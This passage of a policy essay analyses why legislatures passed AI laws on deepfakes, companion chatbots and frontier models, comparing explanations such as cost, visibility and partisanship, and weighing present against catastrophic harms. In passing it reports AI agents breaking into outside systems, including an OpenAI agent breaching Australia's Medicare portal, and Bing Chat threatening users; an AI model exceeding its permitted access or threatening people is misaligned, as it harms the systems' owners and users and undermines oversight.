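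That test would protect developers from an official who wanted to block a model for political reasons. It would also be very hard to meet before a model is released, when the government may have only test results and experts may disagree about what they mean. An agency could have strong grounds for thinking a model is dangerous and still be unable to show that disaster was imminent.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft still shows that a company's general support for regulation doesn't reliably predict which specific rules it will ask for. It also shows how far the debate had moved since SB 1047, when several of the largest companies argued against any binding state rule on catastrophic risk.

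### The companies' case

Companies make a serious argument against state regulation when they say that complying with even a sensible law costs money. Suppose 20 states pass chatbot laws and each requires $50,000 of legal and engineering work. The $1 million total would hardly matter to OpenAI, but a startup with $3 million in revenue would spend a third of it on compliance. A single national law might protect users about as well for a fraction of the cost.

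State laws can also impose different requirements on the same product. *US States Move Forward With AI Laws*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a model that might need a bias audit in Colorado, watermarks in California and incident reports in New York. The article says that some of these rules are reasonable but that Congress should set them. Colorado has since dropped its bias assessments, so that example no longer applies.

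The argument that preemption is needed to end conflicting state rules is weakest for frontier safety laws, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text and small companies are largely exempt. It is stronger for companion chatbots. Brennen reports that Republican-backed bills tend to have stricter age checks and more parental oversight than Democratic ones, so a company may need to treat the same teenager differently in neighbouring states. Yet Trump's order told his advisers to leave child safety, among other subjects, to the states. If the main purpose of preemption were to end conflicting rules, chatbot laws would be among the first to be replaced.

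Competition with China is the other main argument, and Speaker Mike Johnson used it in September 2026 to reject a moratorium on AI development. If American developers have to wait while Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose an economic and military advantage, and the most capable models might come from companies that American law cannot reach. This is a real objection to a long pause or a ban on releasing certain models. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident within 72 hours, which would take some staff time but need not delay a model. China also regulates its own developers, and since 2023 has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch.

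## Is visibility really the cause?

Lobbying shaped AI laws whether or not anyone could name a victim, which leaves less for visibility to explain. How much less depends partly on why some topics produce more laws than others. Legislators may introduce more bills on those topics, or each bill may be more likely to pass. If legislators win votes by helping visible victims, bills on those harms should pass at an unusually high rate.

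### More bills or better odds?

Most state bills fail. The *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025), from the legislative data vendor Quorum, counts 130,120 state bills in the first half of 2025, of which 15,951 (about 12%) became law. Rates for whole sessions are higher. Van Erven (2026), in *2026 State Session Recap Report*, reports a median of 19.5%, with state rates ranging from 1.1% in Minnesota to almost 70% in Colorado.

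Brennen's count of chatbot laws stops on 1 July, so the half-year rate is the fairer comparison. Brennen counted 14 laws from more than 100 bills, or a little under 14%. Companion chatbot bills were therefore about as likely to pass as other state bills, despite the publicised deaths.

The table compares this rate with others. The deepfake, health care and government figures come from MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025). The 2025 figures for chatbots, frontier models and high-risk systems come from Gluck, Do and Rice's *The State of State AI* (2025), which covers only bills likely to affect private companies. The table adjusts these figures for governors' later decisions.

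| Subject | Period | Bills | Laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All state bills | First half of 2025 | 130,120 | 15,951 | 12% |
| All AI bills | 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 12% |
| Deepfakes | 2025, part-year | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| Governments' own use of AI | 2025, part-year | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| AI in health care | 2025, part-year | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| Chatbots of all kinds | 2025 | 8 or 9 | 4 | Nearly half |
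| Companion chatbots | First half of 2026 | Over 100 | 14 | Under 14% |
| Frontier models | 2025 | 6 or 7 | 2 | About 30% |
| New laws on "high-risk" AI | 2025 | About 24 | 0 | 0% |

Chatbot laws surged entirely because legislators introduced more bills. Gluck and her co-authors' figures imply eight or nine chatbot bills in 2025. Early in 2026 their organisation was following 98 in 34 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). The number of bills rose more than tenfold and the number of laws only three- or fourfold, so a smaller share of bills became law. Van Erven found something similar across all subjects in the 15 states that enacted the most bills. Passage rates varied only from 20% to 36% by topic, and the topics with the most laws were mainly those with the most bills.

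The share of bills that pass can still understate the effect of publicised victims. A state needs only one chatbot law, so if its legislators file five rival bills and pass one, the pass rate is 20% even though the state has acted. Fourteen states passed a chatbot law in six months. If about 34 states considered one, roughly two in five of them acted within a single session, which is quick for a new subject.

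Deepfake bills passed more often than the other AI bills that MultiState tracked in 2025, only about 9% of which passed. But bills on governments' own use of AI passed nearly as often as deepfake bills, and hardly any of them involved a famous victim. Most bills in both groups cost private companies little, so the high passage rate of deepfake bills could be due to visibility, low cost or both.

Deepfake bills also cover different harms. In an analysis of state bills, DU CAID counts roughly 130 on elections and about 40 on intimate images, and says legislators treat deepfakes as a "manageable, concrete problem". A fake campaign advertisement often injures nobody in particular, yet 69 of the election bills advanced. A bill can advance without becoming law, but this suggests that legislators do not need a sympathetic victim to take up a harm they can easily describe.

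There are too few frontier bills to give a useful passage rate. If one more had passed in 2025, their rate would have matched that of chatbot bills. The rate also depends on where legislators introduced the bills. Gluck and colleagues, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, LexBlog and Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) together describe frontier bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Minnesota, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Several of those legislatures pass very few bills on any subject. In van Erven's figures, Massachusetts had enacted 1.8% of its bills and Michigan 4.4%.

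If each of the ten states had considered one frontier bill, with the same chance of passing as the average bill there, we would expect about 1.8 laws, compared with the three that actually passed. Chance alone would produce three or more about a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough because some states considered several frontier bills, but it doesn't support the idea that legislatures are unusually likely to reject such bills.

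None of the 24 bills on high-risk AI passed, a much worse result than average. This category includes most broad bills against algorithmic discrimination. If each bill had independently had a 12% chance of passing, the chance of all 24 failing would have been about one in twenty. The result is less surprising than that figure suggests, because the same opponents fought similar bills in many states, so the outcomes were not independent.

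Trackers' counts differ even more for single topics than for AI laws as a whole. The Free State Foundation (2026) found 22 chatbot bills in March 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum was following 98. For 2025, *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, classified 64 bills under biometrics and deepfakes, while MultiState counted 301 on deepfakes alone. A passage rate calculated from one organisation's count of laws and another's count of bills could therefore be far too high or too low.

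Famous cases are weaker evidence than these counts. Many people know about Elliston Berry partly because a law followed, and anyone who looks for victims by starting from laws will miss those whose cases didn't lead to one. In a less famous example, Maryland Senator Katie Fry Hester proposed one bill on high-risk AI and another on companion chatbots, and both stalled amid industry opposition, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. She expects a children's chatbot bill to do better next year.

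### Narrow rules are easier to write and cheaper to obey

If simplicity and cost decide which bills pass, modest bills should do better than demanding ones on the same harm, and should pass even when the harm has no victims yet. Governor Newsom's decisions fit both predictions. On both frontier models and chatbots, he signed the less demanding bill and vetoed the more demanding one.

The pattern holds beyond California. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared six state frontier bills with the EU's rules and the industry's voluntary commitments. The bills with the strictest requirements for developers failed, and those that matched companies' existing practice became law. Michigan's bill and the three state laws all left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Legislators also removed outside evaluations from New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53.

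Legislators treated other AI harms similarly. Of the seven chatbot bills that passed at least one chamber in 2025, six required companies to tell users that the chatbot was not human. Connecticut's SB 2 began as a broad bill on high-risk systems. The state Senate passed it only after narrowing it mainly to transparency, and it still did not become law. In 2026 Maryland, where the chatbot bill stalled, became the first state to ban surveillance pricing, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*. Such laws typically exempt loyalty programmes and discounts, which spares shops much of the cost. The shoppers these laws protect are anonymous, so visibility does not explain Maryland's ban well.

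Cost doesn't explain everything, though. In 2026 Minnesota banned online services from offering AI tools that "nudify" photographs. The law sets penalties of up to $500,000 per violation and lets victims sue. No governor has signed a frontier bill that bans a whole product. California's and Oregon's chatbot laws also let injured users sue, while none of the three frontier laws does. Legislators seem willing to impose harsher terms when they can picture the victim. The nudify companies are also small and disreputable, which made the ban easier to pass than a ban on a Google product would have been.

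### Present harms are better evidenced

Legislators may favour present harms because they can check them. A committee can look at a deepfake or read a chat log, whereas experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. This would be a reasonable way to set priorities, and it would have little to do with sympathy or votes.

The record on high-risk AI contradicts the idea that good evidence of harm is enough to produce laws. Researchers have studied biased software for years, and state AI committees discussed it more than any catastrophic risk. The evidence of bias across a population was good, but a rejected applicant still couldn't prove what had happened to her. Strong evidence appears to help a bill much more when it concerns one person and one product.

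Governments have sometimes acted on evidence of what a model could do, even when no one had been hurt. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House had opposed regulating frontier models but then briefly considered reviewing the most capable ones before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. But that month the federal government also used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

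California enacted further laws in September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems. The laws covered independent checks of frontier models, and Newsom brought one deadline forward to May 2027. Nobody had died in the break-ins, so evidence explains these responses better than identifiable victims do. But the break-ins were also front-page news, which makes the effect of evidence hard to separate completely from that of visibility.

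### Frontier risk looks like a federal matter

A model trained in California can be used to attack a power grid in Ohio, so a state legislator might reasonably leave frontier AI safety to the federal government. OpenAI made this argument when it opposed SB 1047. If legislators generally agreed, states would avoid the subject and Congress would take it up.

Nearly the reverse happened, as three states passed frontier laws and Congress passed none. Federal officials did claim the subject through the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which made agreements with five leading developers to examine models before release. But the companies signed voluntarily, and the agreements cannot replace a statute.

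The argument may still have discouraged legislators in states with no large developers. A Nebraska legislator might doubt that a state law could change how a San Francisco company trains a model, whereas the company would find a California law harder to ignore. This would explain why so few states considered frontier bills, but not why governors weakened the bills that passed.

Intimate deepfakes are a national problem too. Images cross state borders as easily as software does, which is partly why Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The federal law did not stop states from legislating. By July 2025, 45 states had passed laws on sexual deepfakes, up from 32 at the start of the year, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025).

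### Federal threats spared child safety

The December 2025 order threatened states over their AI laws but signalled that child safety was a safer subject for legislation. If the order caused the surge in chatbot legislation, legislators should have moved towards exempt subjects after it was issued, and those under the most pressure should have dropped the other subjects.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money led Virginia legislators to hold back on AI bills, and that the White House directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah. PYMNTS also describes an initial chilling effect across the states. The threat later weakened. By September the Commerce Department had missed its deadlines and the administration had filed no suit of its own, although Engine notes that the Justice Department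 joined a case against Colorado's 2024 law.

The order came too late to explain most of the pattern. By then states had passed dozens of deepfake laws and the first chatbot laws, and they had rejected every broad discrimination bill of 2025. The order probably did affect the mix of subjects in early 2026.

In a small test of the exemption, adding child-safety provisions to frontier bills didn't remove the objections to the rest of them. Legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah proposed bills in 2026 that combined catastrophic risk with child safety, according to Pluribus News. Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah enacted no frontier law, though Nebraska did pass a separate chatbot law. The White House opposed Utah's bill despite its child-protection plans.

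### How AI bills avoid or acquire partisan conflict

The four explanations above leave out party politics, which may account for some of the retreat on algorithmic discrimination. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators and then studied how four early AI laws passed (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026).

The survey went by email to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, or about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Nobody from California or Texas took part. The survey also came before ChatGPT, so it shows what legislators thought when few voters had used a chatbot.

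About two thirds of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern, with only small differences between the parties. The parties disagreed more about remedies. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 percentage points less supportive of expanding the government's expertise in AI. They also disagreed about particular uses, such as policing, where half of Democrats but fewer than a fifth of Republicans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

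The researchers found five state laws regulating AI from 2019 to 2022 and left out one because they could not get enough of its records. The first of the remaining four was from Idaho, where software helped decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters of a 2019 bill warned that the software could be racially biased. Opponents called the bias "theoretical" and the bill a solution in search of a problem. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept public access to its documents, and passed the bill unanimously.

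Idaho's bill had no famous victim, but it had the support of the American Bail Coalition. The coalition's member companies would lose business if software led courts to release more defendants without bail, and its director helped draft the bill and testified for it. An industry threatened by AI can therefore push for legislation as victims' families did with chatbots, and with more money and experience.

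Legislation can cause partisan conflict when its remedy changes, as happened in Illinois. In 2019, legislators from both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of those employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

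In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI focused on racial discrimination. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some Republicans supported a bill that restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, although it was stricter than the insurance bill. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it.

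Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of positioning "subsystem shopping", where advocates attach a new issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of support. A hiring bill can be about employment, privacy or race, and legislators already have party positions on some of those subjects. Advocates can also gain wide support by asking for very little. The researchers warn that agreement on simple notices may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down once someone proposes a stronger rule.

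This gives a reason for the collapse of discrimination bills that is unrelated to how visible the victims are. "Protect children from chatbots" divides the parties less than "prevent racial bias in hiring", whatever the evidence for each. The study covers only laws that passed, as its authors acknowledge, so it cannot show how often partisan conflict killed a bill. Four laws are also too few to separate the effects of framing and remedy, since the bills that stressed race often imposed heavier duties too.

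### The European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia

Other countries have different parties, courts and technology industries, so a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to come from American politics.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, shows that legislatures can regulate AI without waiting for well-known victims. The Act puts duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and lending, and separately regulates the most capable general-purpose models. CSIS found that the EU's frontier rules cover more models, risks and types of harm than any current American state law.

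The EU then weakened parts of the Act. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported at the end of April 2026 that negotiators had agreed on amendments, about three months before most of the Act was due to apply. Member states had proposed delaying the high-risk duties by up to 16 months from August 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). Constangy's *AI Regulation in Flux* adds that the amendments narrowed the definition of a high-risk system and added prohibitions, including one on non-consensual intimate content.

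In one package, the EU therefore postponed rules on diffuse harms and added a ban on a visible one, a few months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. This strongly supports the claim about visibility, but it fits the explanation based on cost equally well. The high-risk duties would have applied to thousands of ordinary companies, many of which complained about them, whereas very few respectable companies sell software that makes fake nude images of real people.

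There is a similar contrast in Britain, which has no federal system. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes, and a 2025 law made it a crime to create them. The government did not bring the offence of creating them into force until February 2026, soon after the Grok scandal. As with the DEFIANCE Act in the US Senate, the scandal sped up a measure legislators had already written.

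In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation governing the developers of the most powerful AI models. It has a large majority in the House of Commons, but Parliament still has not passed any. Legislative deadlock and disputes with the states cannot explain the delay. Ministers' wish to attract AI investment is a likelier reason, though it is hard for outsiders to prove.

South Korea's law was the fastest to pass in this comparison and is one of the broadest. In late August 2024, reports revealed that users of Telegram chat rooms were sharing sexual deepfakes of students and teachers. About a month later, on 26 September, the National Assembly voted to punish people who possess or watch such material with up to three years in prison.

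Three months after that vote, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which covers "high-impact" systems in fields such as hiring and health care and sets safety requirements for the largest models. The broad law was slower, since legislators had debated earlier drafts for years, but its passage counts against the idea that a crowded agenda leaves room only for visible harms. The law also costs companies little. Much of it promotes the AI industry, its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines after it took effect in January 2026.

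Australia's parliament took less than three months in 2024 to pass a federal law against sharing sexual deepfakes. The government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI that September but set them aside in December 2025 in favour of existing laws. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning stricter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

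The Medicare breach centred on a recognisable institution rather than an injured person. That was enough to put AI rules back on the agenda within two months, as Birkland's account of focusing events would predict. It is too early to count this as a success for visibility, because so far there is only a plan, not a law, and the earlier safeguards also began as a plan.

### Ranking the explanations

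Of the possible explanations, a rule's cost and simplicity have the most support. They explain why light frontier AI laws passed without any victims, why strict chatbot bills failed even though people had been harmed, and why South Korea's broad law has such small fines. They are less able to explain Minnesota's ban on nudify tools and the DEFIANCE Act, which would cost AI companies little but still hasn't become law.

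Visibility comes next, but it mainly explains which harms legislators take up and when. It fits the tenfold rise in chatbot bills, the month it took South Korea to act, and Britain's sudden decision to bring its deepfake offence into force. The evidence that it improves a bill's chances once introduced is weaker. Visibility would rank above cost if the question were only what gets onto the agenda.

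Partisan framing ranks third. It explains well why discrimination bills failed while bills on equally broad concerns about privacy or transparency did not, but the evidence for it is limited to four laws and a small survey. Federal threats rank lower because they can explain only part of one year in one country, although the reports from Virginia are fairly direct evidence that they had some effect.

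The quality of the evidence explains less than it first appears to, since legislators did little about well-documented bias. It may become more important if AI agents keep causing incidents that investigators can reconstruct. The idea that states leave frontier risk to the federal government has the least support. The states that passed the most important frontier laws didn't wait for the federal government, and Britain's national government still hasn't acted on frontier risk, even though it has no states to leave it to.

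## Is it a mistake to deal with visible harms first?

Legislatures took up intimate deepfakes and companion chatbots before most other AI harms, largely because people could see the victims. That could be the right order even if legislators arrived at it for political reasons. Researchers disagree about whether it is right because they differ on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anyone.

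### The case for starting with demonstrated harms

A girl whose classmates have shared a fake nude image of her deserves legislators' help now. The victims of a future catastrophe would matter just as much, but nobody knows whether there will be any. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted critically in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment). El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, likewise argues that observable risks need governing at once and that speculative ones divert attention from them.

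Legislators also know more about demonstrated harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is now robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media, while the evidence on future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A regulator can count how many images websites removed within 48 hours and change the rule if it isn't working, but can learn much less about a frontier safety law from a year without a catastrophe.

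Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend. They also reject basing policy on estimates of its probability. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have only personal judgement, unlike insurers, who can count past car accidents, or poker players, who can calculate their odds. The forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

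They expected organisations to give AI systems important powers only after the systems had proved reliable in less critical work. That part of their argument looks weaker after 2026, when AI agents broke into government websites and reached systems that nobody had decided to let them use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that early rules on uncertain risks will themselves do harm. If governments allow only a few companies to build powerful models, those companies gain power over everyone else. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they give the example of encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these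 restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose AI laws in general. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

However, good evidence of a harm does not show which remedy will work, so a legislature can correctly identify who is suffering and still pass a law that does little for them. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that children's suicides show a need for chatbot rules but objects that many bills copy age checks and bans from social media laws.

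The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, criticizes the idea of a speculative risk in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as non-speculative, but the paper points out that forecasters also disagree widely about how likely it is. On one forecasting site, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the danger that AI might erode social trust, but no one has a precise model of how that would happen.

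The group also recalls early March 2020, when some commentators thought a pandemic was too uncertain to worry about, although the new coronavirus was already spreading exponentially. The worriers were right in this one case, but the group concedes that other scares came to nothing. Its more modest claim, that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if the risk were zero, is harder to dispute, but it doesn't give legislators a reliable probability.

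### Harms that leave little proof

If legislatures wait for proof, they will favour the harms that are easier to prove. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of what AI does. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the product without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler biases remain in how it describes people. A system may also work well until it fails disastrously. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

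The first two of these problems apply to harms that are already happening, so waiting for proof disadvantages rejected job applicants as well as the victims of a possible catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser, who dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem". Opponents of Idaho's 2019 bill on pretrial software had used the same phrase.

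Casper and colleagues compare demands for evidence before regulating AI with those that tobacco and fossil fuel interests once made. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". They print both statements, unlabelled, beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

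These comparisons show how an industry can exploit doubt, but they don't show that the doubt about AI is mistaken. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was disputing strong evidence. No comparable finding exists for AI catastrophe. Tobacco and AI are more alike in who holds the information, a comparison California's expert report also makes.

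Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, and they don't conclude that governments should ban whatever might be dangerous. But weak evidence is a reason to pass a process rule, because reports and outside assessments produce the missing evidence. Without such rules, companies have an incentive not to write dangers down, and their lawyers often advise them not to, because a court might read the document.

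By this standard, Governor Newsom could reasonably have cited thin evidence as a reason to reject SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, but not its audits or incident reports. Companies object that such duties are burdensome and lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers had already promised to do much of this work, and that if reports lead to stricter laws, that will be because legislators found their contents persuasive. Their answer is good, though a reporting rule on its own may prevent very little harm.

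### Losing the ability to act later

Delay does more harm if a government cannot do next year what it could do today. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, but much of his argument depends on facts about computing that his opponents also accept.

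Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which a government can find because they fill large data centres. Running the finished model takes only a few. Stopping a dangerous model is therefore much easier for a government before training than after it. If a developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Even a developer that kept its model secret and then deleted it could not prove to a rival country that no copies remained.

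The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability also keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the threshold in the state frontier laws, would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. Legislatures will also find it harder to restrain AI developers as the developers become richer and more people and businesses come to depend on AI.

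Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return for any of these changes, and that people may recognise it only after it has passed. He takes this as a reason to act early. A sceptic could reply that the same reasoning would justify acting early on almost anything.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the kind of control Barnett wants to preserve would work. Nuclear treaties are enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and rivals can match a frontier model within months. Controls might gain only those few months, and to extend the delay, governments would have to require licences for new models and ban open ones. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather see the effort go into resilience, such as better computer security for hospitals and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which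 would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

Barnett sees a physical bottleneck, since a handful of factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips. It matters for training a model, but much less for running one that has already spread. His case is therefore strongest before a dangerous model exists, while resilience has its strongest case once one has escaped control. For now he asks governments to track chips and require developers to report what their models can do, measures that are far less burdensome than a halt. His full plan would also need international inspections, which no state legislature can arrange.

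### A ranking with invented numbers

A legislature can choose which harms to deal with first by comparing the losses from each. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* recommends setting priorities by urgency and by the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm. The legislature also has to consider what a law would achieve and how long it would take to pass. All the figures in the table are invented.

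| | Frequent moderate harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when it happens | $10,000 for each of 20,000 people a year | $500 billion |
| Chance in any year | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $200 million | $500 million |
| Share of the loss the rule prevents | 40% | 5% |
| Loss avoided a year | $80 million | $25 million |
| Committee time needed | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Yearly loss avoided per week of work | $40 million | $5 million |

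The catastrophe has the larger expected loss, but a week of legislative work on the moderate harm avoids eight times as much loss as a week spent on the catastrophe, because the rule against that harm works better and passes sooner.

The second ranking depends heavily on the probability of an AI catastrophe. If it were 1 in 100 a year, the catastrophe rule would avoid $50 million per week of work and would rank first. The two rules tie at 1 in 125, and nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that.

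Expert surveys do not settle which rule should come first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. But the study's examples of a catastrophe ranged from a million deaths to a financial loss of $100 billion, which is about what Hurricane Katrina cost. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. Even at this much higher probability, the smaller loss of $100 billion would give the catastrophe rule about $21 million per week of work, still less than the rule on the moderate harm.

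The rule's effectiveness matters just as much. With the original probability, the catastrophe rule would have to prevent 40% of the expected loss to tie in the ranking, and a law that only requires companies to publish their plans is unlikely to do that. A ban on releasing dangerous models might prevent more, but it would also face more opposition. If a stricter rule prevented four times as much loss but took four times as long to pass, its rank would not change.

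Irreversibility can change the order even when the probability stays low. Suppose the legislature has five weeks for AI each year, so it can pass only one of the rules now and must leave the other until next year. Both would otherwise work for ten years. Delaying the rule on the moderate harm loses one year's benefit, or $80 million. Delaying the catastrophe rule loses $25 million, but suppose there is also a 30% chance that dangerous models will spread in the meantime and make the rule useless. That puts another nine years of benefits, worth $225 million, at risk. The expected cost of delay is then:

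$25 million + 0.3 × $225 million = $92.5 million

The catastrophe rule should now go first. If the chance of losing the opportunity were 20%, the cost of delay would be $70 million and the rule on the moderate harm would go first again.

The first rule on a visible harm is also likely to be worth more than the second. If the first rule prevents $80 million of the moderate harm a year, $120 million remains. Another bill that took two weeks and prevented 10% of the remainder would prevent $6 million of harm per week of legislative work, barely more than the catastrophe rule. So even if a legislature is right to start with chatbots, it may be wrong to spend the next session on them too.

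If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, the calculation cannot help them compare rules by cost, because any probability of extinction above zero puts it first. The table also counts each dollar lost equally, whoever loses it, so it leaves out any special duty to people who are already suffering.

### Do the two compete?

Critics often say that catastrophic-risk campaigns distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes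 were and how serious each would be.

In the first experiment, reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of its ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave some support to the idea that existential risk distracts people from present harms, because participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where all the groups thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

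These results are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, at least for people who have just read a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage. The researchers measured 19 outcomes, none of which concerned what legislators do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the effects on funding and regulators' attention remain open questions.

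Survey respondents can become more worried about catastrophe without becoming less worried about bias. But a committee that spends an afternoon on frontier models cannot spend it on hiring software, so public concern about both harms could rise while only one gets a hearing.

There is no clear sign that laws on visible harms have crowded out laws on long-term risks, or the reverse. In 2025 Governor Newsom signed California's frontier safety law and its law on companion chatbots two weeks apart. Congress passed neither kind of law before the November 2026 election, but disputes over preemption and the duty of care explain that better than a shortage of time alone. Supporters of the two causes have sometimes helped each other, as they did in defeating the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

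Work on present harms might reduce long-term risks directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other dangers to humanity worse. If deepfakes led people to distrust every recording, for example, a government might struggle to convince them that an emergency was real. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Campaigners may have a more practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

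Some rules would serve both causes. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", since both sides want developers to be more open, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They disagree most about how widely to share powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because they spread power and help defenders, while Barnett fears that publishing one dangerous model would be impossible to undo. A legislature cannot satisfy both sides on that question by passing one bill this year and the other the next.

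## What helps legislatures act before a disaster?

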